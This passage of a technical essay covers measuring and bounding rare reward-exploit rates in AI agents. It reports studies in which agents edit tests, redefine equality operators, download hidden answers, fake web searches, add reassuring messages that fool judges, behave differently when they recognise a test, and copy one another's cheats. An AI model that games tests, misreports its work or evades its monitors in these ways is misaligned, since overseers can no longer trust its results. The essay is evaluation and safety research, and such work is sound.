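
where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Given the text before position t, the average of the first bracket is the probability that the model assigns to v at that position. Replacing the bracket with this probability gives a sum with the same average, p:

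S(y) = Σ over positions t π(v | text before t) × [ v has not appeared before t ]

Suppose a three-token output doesn't contain the word, but the model gave the word probabilities of 2, 5 and 1 in a billion at the three positions. Counting occurrences gives 0 for this output, while summing the probabilities gives 8 in a billion. Every output therefore adds something to the estimate, and the same outputs can be used for every word in the vocabulary.

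This method used about a million ordinary outputs from GPT-2 to estimate the rarest word's probability at 4 in a billion, with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Counting would need more than 4 trillion outputs for the same precision. The gain is smaller when the event requires three words, because an output contributes to the estimate only if the other two have already appeared. For "the", "was" and "connect" in any order, half a million outputs gave an estimate of 4 in a million, with a relative standard error of 9%.

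The sum can't provide a reference for the coding agent's exploit rate, because no single next token turns an honest rollout into one that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the exploit always began with one known command, the evaluator could add up the probabilities of that command and would not need importance sampling. An estimator is therefore least useful for the events that are easiest to check this way.

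### Counting events that are less rare

Wu and Hilton counted instead, running small models on about four billion random inputs. That is plenty for a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million, where the standard error is about 5%. The error rises to 15% at 1 in 100 million and 48% at 1 in a billion, according to Parulekar and Liu in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Even 48% is only about a fifth of an order of magnitude, and the estimators they tested typically missed by much more. But the noise can still change which of two similarly accurate estimators scores better.

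Checking an estimator on events common enough to count takes less compute, but the estimator may still be wrong on rarer events. Yang and colleagues tested the Markov chain that rewrites one answer at a time. For a word that appears in 1 in 1,600 outputs, its estimate was within 3% of the truth. At 1 in 87,000 the estimate was 35% too low, and at 1 in 560,000 it was zero. Chains like these can pass the standard convergence test even when they have never reached the event.

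### Planting an exploit

An evaluator can also plant an exploit whose details she knows. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 command-line tasks, as Roth and colleagues did in text games. It leaves either a solution or the tests where the agent can find them, and software records whether the agent uses them. As in the text games, the software detects only planted exploits, and someone still has to count how often the agent uses them.

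To set the rate as well, the evaluator has to plant the exploit in the policy. For example, she could build an agent that, at the start of each rollout, assigns the task to a copy trained to edit test.py with probability 1 in 100,000, and otherwise to the original. If the copy edits the file half the time, the planted exploit has a rate of 1 in 200,000 by construction. Importance sampling would still work on this agent, because a rollout's probability is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two models.

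The planted exploit is probably easier to estimate than a natural one. Every instance of it comes from a single model that cheats readily, while most early exploits in EleutherAI's experiment arose from ordinary reasoning and took many forms. An estimator could pass the planted test and still underestimate the rate of exploits like those by a factor of 100,000.

### Errors that the average hides

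Even with a good reference, which estimator looks best can depend on the error measure. The usual measure is the mean squared relative error, the average of (estimate/p − 1)² over repeated evaluations. The squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, while that of an estimate 100 times too high is 9,801.

For the earlier two-route agent, the evaluator's proposal covers only the edits to test.py, not the more common trick of redefining the equality operator. With 1,000 rollouts, 99% of her estimates are a tenth of the true rate, which gives each a squared relative error of 0.81. The other 1% are about 90 times the true rate, with an error of about 7,900. The true mean squared error is therefore about 80, compared with 10 for plain sampling with the same number of rollouts. But if she repeats the evaluation 20 times, there is an 82% chance that none of the estimates has the large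 error. She would then measure a mean of 0.81 and conclude that her proposal beats plain sampling, although its true error is eight times as large.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern in their results. Their estimates were worst for a word with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, yet squared error improved most over plain sampling on that same word.

They therefore use the *quantile log error*, the log error that 95% of repeated evaluations stay within. The two-route proposal scores about 1, which correctly reflects that its estimates are usually off by a factor of ten. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so plain sampling has a finite score only when fewer than 5% of its evaluations contain no exploits. This requires about 3/p rollouts per evaluation, as in the rule of three.

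The measure excludes the worst 5% of evaluations, so an estimator that was exactly right 96% of the time and returned zero otherwise would get a perfect score.

Scoring estimates by their log error can also reward the wrong answer when an evaluator is unsure. Suppose she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Over a million uses, she should expect 505 exploits, a rate of about 1 in 2,000. But she minimises her expected squared log error by reporting 1 in 10,000, or 100 exploits. Under a *proper* scoring rule, she can't improve her expected score by reporting anything other than her honest average.

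### When the higher estimate wins

The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, is proper:

loss = p/estimate − ln(p/estimate) − 1

It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu designed the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*, which stays finite and makes the extra penalty for underestimates adjustable. For an estimate e, it is

loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ from p to e of (t − p) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

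The integral adds up the distance from the truth at each point from p to e. α determines how much extra weight the lowest probabilities get, and ε keeps that weight finite at zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss for a tenfold error about the same however rare the exploit is. The table gives the loss for tenfold errors when ε is negligible.

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
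|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared relative error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 40.5 |

Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare their activation-space splitting method with quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines activations and tends to overestimate. Each figure below is the average loss over eight kinds of input, and lower is better.

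| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Recombination, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,020 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,550 | 860 |

The estimates are the same in both halves of the table. Splitting scores best, or close to it, when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. Recombination scores best by a wide margin when underestimates are penalized more, because it tends to overestimate and so avoids the largest penalties.

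A few severe underestimates account for much of the gap at α = 2. In the two-layer model, more than 90% of splitting's loss came from one of the eight kinds of input. Splitting's lead at α = 1.5 is also less secure than it appears in the table. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times in the reference count, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination, especially in the two-layer model, though it stayed ahead when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

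Importance sampling over the input text came last at both settings. Wu and Hilton ranked it above recombination, but after an adjustment that replaced its many zero estimates. The penalty for a zero estimate depends on ε, which the person running the comparison chooses. At α = 2, the penalty for estimating zero for a 1-in-10-million event is about 300,000 with the ε used for these figures, and a tenth of that with an ε ten times larger.

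### Mistakes by the judge

A text search can show exactly whether an output contains a given word, but identifying exploits requires a judge, which can make mistakes. The coding agent produces about 10 exploits in a million rollouts. A judge that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless rollouts would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, or 100 for every exploit.

The standard correction uses the judge's *sensitivity* s, the share of exploits it flags, and its false-alarm rate f, the share of harmless rollouts it flags. The share of all rollouts that it flags is

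a = s·p + f·(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a paper from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in s and f.

The correction is nearly useless for the coding agent. Even if the evaluator knows s and f exactly, the number of flags in a million rollouts varies by about 32 either way, so she would estimate 10 exploits, plus or minus 32. Reducing the error to 20% would take 250 million rollouts, 100 times as many as with a perfect judge. She would also have to measure f to within 2 in a million, which would take another 250 million hand-labelled harmless rollouts. With 10,000 labelled rollouts, the error in f alone would be about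 30 times the exploit rate, and the corrected rate could easily be negative.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another correction, which starts from the share of exploits in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's flags. Here, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing no exploits. The evaluator could take s and f from tests on another model, but the same paper points out that this assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models. A new policy with a new kind of exploit could easily break that assumption.

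Having a person read the flagged rollouts takes much less work. For a 20% error, the evaluator needs 2.5 million rollouts, and she checks only the 2,500 or so that the judge flags. She has to check them carefully, because if she wrongly confirms 1 in 100 of the false alarms, her estimate will be twice the true rate.

Reading the flagged cases does not reveal the exploits that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model judging customer transactions handled by AI agents recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If a judge with that sensitivity flagged 10% of cases and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be around 50%. The paper treats this as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity per kind of fault rather than per case. In one of its datasets the judge flagged nothing, so the same calculation gives an estimate of zero. The paper concludes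 that, without human labels, a rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate, which is right as long as the judge's sensitivity is unknown.

### Misjudged rollouts with large weights

False alarms remain a problem under importance sampling, even though it makes exploits common among the sampled rollouts, because harmless rollouts carry much larger weights than exploits. In the two-route example, p is 1 in 10,000 and a harmless rollout from the proposal has a weight of 2. A single false alarm among 1,000 rollouts therefore adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 39% of evaluations would contain at least one.

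A missed exploit can bias the estimate just as badly in the other direction. A rollout in which the agent redefines the operator has a weight of 9, compared with 0.00002 for one in which it edits test.py. Redefining the operator accounts for nine-tenths of the target policy's exploits, so if the judge recognises only the edits, the estimate will average a tenth of the true rate, however many rollouts the evaluator draws. She could easily miss the problem if she checked the judge on the proposal's rollouts without weighting them, because it would catch more than 99.99% of the exploits there. She should therefore measure sensitivity with the same weights as the exploit rate, and check the rollouts with the largest weights by hand, whether or not the judge flagged them.

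### How accurate exploit judges are

Gabor and colleagues compared several judges on 308 programs written by two coding agents. They had confirmed 12 of these programs as reward exploits. GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Four of these five mistakes were on coding problems whose tests were faulty or too strict, where people could also disagree about what counts as an exploit. The older GPT-3.5 missed half of the exploits.

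With only 12 exploits, the 95% interval for GPT-5's miss rate runs from 2% to 48%. The true miss rate could also be higher than measured, because Gabor and colleagues assumed a program was not an exploit if none of their detection methods flagged it.

Hidden tests did worse than the model judges. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and only seven of these were reward exploits. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and three used shortcuts that Gabor and colleagues classified separately.

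METR's evaluation of GPT-5 found 18 exploits in 789 runs on longer tasks. The judge missed the same share of exploits but had a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. It would therefore have flagged about 35 honest runs and 15 exploits, so most of its flags would have been false even though the exploit rate was over 2%.

A larger test comes from Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, who collected 3,632 rollouts with exploits and 2,352 honest ones from 331 command-line tasks. The judge's AUC was 0.97 when it could read the agent's reasoning and 0.92 when it could not. That looks like a small loss, but the AUC averages over all possible thresholds. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, give the share of exploits caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts:

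| What the judge could read | Exploits caught |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the instruction to cheat | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of cheating | 62% |
| Only commands and their output | 44% |

The paper attributes these figures to GPT-5.4 in one place and to three judges combined in another. The agents had also been told to cheat, so their exploits may be more obvious than those of an agent that cheats unprompted.

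Belenky and colleagues trained a much smaller detector that runs on a laptop. On the same cleaned-up data and at the same false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of exploits and the model judge caught 71%. They roughly estimate that a model judge costs about a cent per rollout and their detector about a ten-thousandth of that, so judging 2.5 million rollouts would cost a few dollars instead of $25,000. But the detector relied heavily on the agent's reasoning, and a version trained without it caught only 23%.

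For the coding agent, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 50,000 false flags for every 10 exploits. These data also could not confirm that a judge is accurate enough for such a rare exploit, because even a judge that flagged none of the 2,352 honest rollouts could have a false-alarm rate as high as 1 in 780.

For some exploits, a judge can find little evidence in the finished work. *BenchShield* describes a task in which agents had to match telecom records that referred to the same customer. One agent used the data provided, while another downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both received full reward. *BenchShield* therefore records events outside the agent's own transcript, such as which files reached the grader and where the reward came from. It identified exploits with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript.

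But exploits made up 69% of its human-labelled collection, so a detector that flagged every rollout would have scored 69%. The 96% also doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. If the 96% applies to all 456 rollouts, about 18 were misclassified, and the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 18 were missed exploits, to about 13%, if all 18 were exploit-free rollouts flagged by mistake.

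## From an estimate to an upper bound

Even with a perfect judge, an estimate of 1 in 100,000 does not show that the exploit rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the sample may have missed a route to the exploit. An upper bound has to allow for such a route, so it takes far more compute than an estimate.

### The hidden route

Suppose that one coding agent never exploits its tests. A second agent is identical, except that it exploits them in a share h of its rollouts, using a method nobody has thought of. If an evaluator runs n rollouts of the second agent, the probability that none of them contains the exploit is (1 − h)^n. In that case, the results look the same as they would for the first agent.

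If h is 1/n, this happens 37% of the time. The evaluator then reports the same bound for the flawed agent as she would have for the flawless one, and that bound is wrong if it is below 1/n. To be wrong at most 5% of the time, she can report a bound below 1/n for the flawless agent in at most 14% of evaluations (0.05/0.37). This limit holds however she analyses the rollouts, even if she uses splitting or extrapolation.

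Importance sampling makes the problem worse, because some of the rollouts come from an altered policy that may never take the hidden route. If a share a of the n rollouts comes from the target policy, the chance of missing the route is (1 − a·h)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

h ≈ 3/(a·n)

With a = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the evaluator can rule out only hidden routes with a probability above 6 in 10,000. Plain sampling with the same number of rollouts would rule out those above 3 in 10,000. If every rollout comes from the proposal, she can't rule out hidden routes of any probability.

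Access to the model's weights does not change this. She can calculate the exact probability of every rollout she has seen, but 10,000 long rollouts are a negligible share of all the rollouts the agent could produce. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, she cannot use the weights she observes to certify coverage of paths that have not appeared. This limit would not apply to a mathematical proof about the policy, because a proof does not rely on a sample.

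### Defensive mixtures

A *defensive mixture* draws each rollout from the target policy with probability a, and from the proposal otherwise. The importance weight then has a ceiling:

w(y) = π(y) / [ a·π(y) + (1 − a)·q(y) ] ≤ 1/a

*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) credits the idea to Hesterberg. It also warns that a learned proposal can fit its target well and still give an estimate with infinite variance. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) proves that mixing a learned proposal with a suitable fixed distribution keeps the estimate unbiased and its variance bounded.

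In the two-route example, a mixture with a = 0.5 lowers the weight of the neglected route from 9 to 1.8. Reaching a 20% error then takes about 405,000 rollouts instead of two million. Plain sampling needs only 250,000, but this mixture never needs more than about twice as many as plain sampling.

An evaluator who suspects several routes to the exploit can include several proposals in the mixture. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) gives an example in which the user knows roughly where the rare events lie but not how widely to sample around them. The mixture has 108 proposals plus the original distribution, and the method adjusts their shares.

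The ceiling holds only if the evaluator chooses the policy once, at the start of each rollout. If she instead mixes the two policies at every token, as Angell and colleagues did, the ceiling over T tokens is (1/a)^T, which is about 10³⁰¹ for a = 0.5 and T = 1,000.

### What it takes to go lower

To justify a bound well below 3/n, the evaluator has to assume something about the exploits she has not seen. Different methods make different assumptions, and she can only partly test each assumption.

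| Method | Assumption | Partial test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The proposal covers every important route | Calculate the weights of exploits found by other means | Routes that nobody has found |
| Splitting | The progress score rises before an exploit | Check the score on the way to known exploits | Exploits that arrive in a single step |
| Extrapolation | The tail continues in the same pattern | Predict a larger set of tasks from a smaller one | A kind of task missing from both sets |
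| Adversarial search | The search has known power against every kind of exploit that matters | Plant exploits and search without knowing what they are | Exploits unlike the planted ones |

If a user reports an exploit, the evaluator can test coverage with little compute by calculating that rollout's probability under both policies. A weight of 1,000 would show that the proposal undersamples this route, even if her own sample had suggested no problem.

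Doubt about the coverage assumption lowers the confidence in the bound. If the evaluator has a 95% bound that depends on coverage, and thinks there is a 10% chance that coverage fails, she can rely on only about 86% confidence (0.9 × 0.95), however many rollouts she draws from the proposal.

### Dividing 10,000 rollouts

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 rollouts of the coding agent that edits test.py once in 100,000 rollouts. If she wants only the lowest bound that needs no assumption about routes, she should spend everything on plain sampling. She would see no exploits 90% of the time and could report a rate below 3 in 10,000. Spending some of the budget elsewhere weakens that bound but tells her more about particular exploits:

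| Use | Rollouts | Result in this example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, one fresh task each | 6,000 | No exploits | All recognisable exploits together: below 5 in 10,000 |
| Proposal trained to edit test.py | 2,000 | About 1,000 edits | Edits to test.py: about 1 in 100,000, if the proposal covers them |
| Adversarial search | 2,000 | 18 of 20 planted exploits found, nothing new in the real agent | Exploits like the planted ones are less likely |

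She trains the proposal on written examples, so training it uses no rollouts. She then treats the first two rows as one defensive mixture of 8,000 rollouts with a = 0.75, so no weight exceeds 1.33. If the edits have an effective sample size of 100, the relative standard error is about 10% and the upper bound for edits is 1.2 in 100,000. That effective sample size is optimistic, since none of the experiments with language models achieved such even weights on rollouts of thousands of tokens.

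The search budget allows 21 searches of 95 rollouts each. Twenty are run on agents with planted exploits to measure the search's power, and only one is run on the real agent.

The developer could then defend this sentence:

> With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 2,000 rollouts of this version of the agent contain an exploit that our judge detects, on tasks drawn from the same distribution and with the same tools.

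At a million uses a day, this allows up to 500 exploits a day, fifty times the true number. If her proposal covers the ways the agent edits test.py, she could add that such edits occur in fewer than 1.2 in 100,000 rollouts. Each claim has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so her confidence in both together is at least 90%. She could not defend the claim that the overall exploit rate is 1 in 100,000, even though it is true.

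She has to fix the division before she sees any results. If she kept adding plain rollouts until the count looked good, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold. The 6,000 plain rollouts also have a 6% chance of containing an exploit, and a single one would raise the bound to 8 in 10,000.

OpenAI has published a bound of this kind. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. A rule they had fixed in advance let them conclude that no new type occurred in more than 2.9 in 100,000 conversations. The rule assumes that the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times, and that at most ten new types exist. A type at the 2.9-in-100,000 limit would appear 20 times on average and would have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer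 than ten times. With ten such types, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

An audit that recognised every case would have given a bound of 0.43 in 100,000 for all new types together. The published bound applies to each type separately, so ten types just below the threshold could add up to 29 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. The evidence is that it would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model.

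### New tasks, new tools, longer runs

Any bound applies only to the test conditions, and the rate can change once people use the model. Williams and colleagues also compared forecast rates with rates in real use, a comparison that is missing for self-driving cars. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast. They made the final forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results from real use.

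For most of the 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecast was within a factor of two or three. The largest error was for a reward exploit called "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because even if the forecast came from a sample with no cases, its 95% interval would have ended at about 13 per 100,000.

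Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, which they suspect came from the software that generated the replies. If the two environments had matched, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

A developer could account for past forecast errors in her bound. If the error for the next exploit is like a random draw from the same distribution as these 20, there is a 1 in 21 chance that it will be a worse underestimate than any of them. Multiplying the bound of 5 in 10,000 by 21 gives about 1%. This is rough, since the 20 errors come from one release and are probably related, but it is better than assuming no error.

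Some changes have little effect on the exploit rate. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested two models on the same machine-learning tasks, running each model with two kinds of agent software. The exploit rates were 50.9% and 58.0% for GPT-5.4, and 71.1% and 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The length of a run can matter more. In the text games of Roth and colleagues, models often had to play several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the exploit. Testing only single games would have missed those cases. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and concluded that evaluations should match real runs in kind and length.

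### The next training run

Further training produces a new policy, and the old bound does not apply to it. Even repeating the same training procedure can give a very different exploit rate. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model ten times on coding problems where it could redefine the function that runs the tests. The main difference between the runs was the order of the training data. Exploits came to outnumber correct answers in six of the ten runs on easier problems and in all ten on harder problems.

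A developer who tested one of the four well-behaved models would learn little about the next run. Even testing all ten gives a 95% interval of 26% to 88% for the share of runs that go wrong on the easier problems. Deng and colleagues found that the model's size, the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of prompts all affect when exploits take hold.

Training can also make the judge less accurate. When Wong and colleagues penalised exploits that a model judge flagged, the policy learned to add explanations and reassuring messages such as "All tests passed!". In the three runs they examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. An evaluator therefore has to measure the judge's errors again on each new policy.

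### Models that recognise a test

A policy may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether finished rollouts came from tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the rollouts from ordinary evaluations as tests, including those from reward-hacking evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues included requests for a file called solution.py.

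A model that can recognise a test when asked may not have noticed it while working, and its written reasoning does not settle whether it did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but its rate of mentioning unprompted that it was being tested was 2.3%, down from 11.0%.

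Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, but none of their three families of methods did so reliably. An evaluator therefore cannot simply remove from her sample the rollouts in which the model recognised the test.

Studies disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study that found little effect in open-weight models and another in which reasoning about being tested increased refusals by Kimi K2.5. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points, while one about a capabilities test had no clear effect. These studies measured answers and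 refusals. The closest evidence on reward exploits is peralice's tentative result that Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when told it was in a benchmark.

Suppose the coding agent likewise exploits its tests a fifth as often when it recognises an evaluation, and that it recognises 99% of evaluation rollouts as evaluations but also mistakes 5% of real ones for them. Its exploit rate in real use would then be 4.6 times its rate in evaluation, and the bound of 5 in 10,000 would become 23 in 10,000. If it never exploited its tests when it recognised an evaluation, the factor would be 95 and the bound would be nearly 5%. If it also recognised every evaluation, no number of evaluation rollouts would give a bound on its rate in real use.

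Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations avoid much of this problem. On three measures of test awareness, the rates in these conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

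### Agents that copy one another

Testing agents one at a time can also miss exploits that spread between them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents coding problems from *ImpossibleBench* and told them not to work around the faulty test. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

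Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, in networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this gap may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would produce more cheats and more cheating neighbours. But cheating also rose sharply in experiments that changed only what the shared record contained.

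Rejecting the cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more, keeping the share of agents that cheated in the networks to 12% after three rounds.

If each exploit leads to m further exploits on average, one original exploit grows to

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

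as long as m is below 1. With m = 0.9, the coding agent's rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If m is above 1, the exploit keeps spreading until few agents are left to copy it. Isolated rollouts give no information about m, so a bound based on them covers only the original exploits.

The effect depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Copying is therefore most worrying where many agents work on the same faulty task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary use.

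### Whether to publish the numbers

Developers already publish verbal judgements of risk. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither term gives a rate that later events could contradict. A numerical forecast can be proved wrong, and the error can be useful. The incorrect forecast for calculator hacking helped expose a fault in OpenAI's test environment, which Williams and colleagues say they have since addressed. They had also registered their forecasts publicly, so readers can see that they later corrected two errors in the comparison, both of which had favoured their method.

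Publication also lets outsiders check the work. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions. Forecasts from public WildChat conversations missed the observed rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. Outsiders could therefore make rough forecasts, but they need the developer's observed rates to check their accuracy.

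One argument against publishing is that readers will drop the conditions. "Fewer than 1.2 in 100,000, if the proposal covers the ways the agent edits test.py" could easily become "1 in 100,000" in a headline, and a manager could use that number to justify a release. The developer can also choose tasks and a judge that make the rate look low. The forecasts may also add little to what is already known. Across all 20 types, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better on most of the types whose rates had changed substantially.

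Publishing too much detail could also spoil later tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work may behave more safely in tests without mentioning that they are being tested. This is a reason to keep the tasks private, but not to withhold the exploit rate or its assumptions. The developer can make misquotation less likely by giving the bound of 1 in 2,000 first and the lower figure only alongside its assumption. She should also state that neither figure applies once she retrains the agent, changes its tools or lets it work with other agents.
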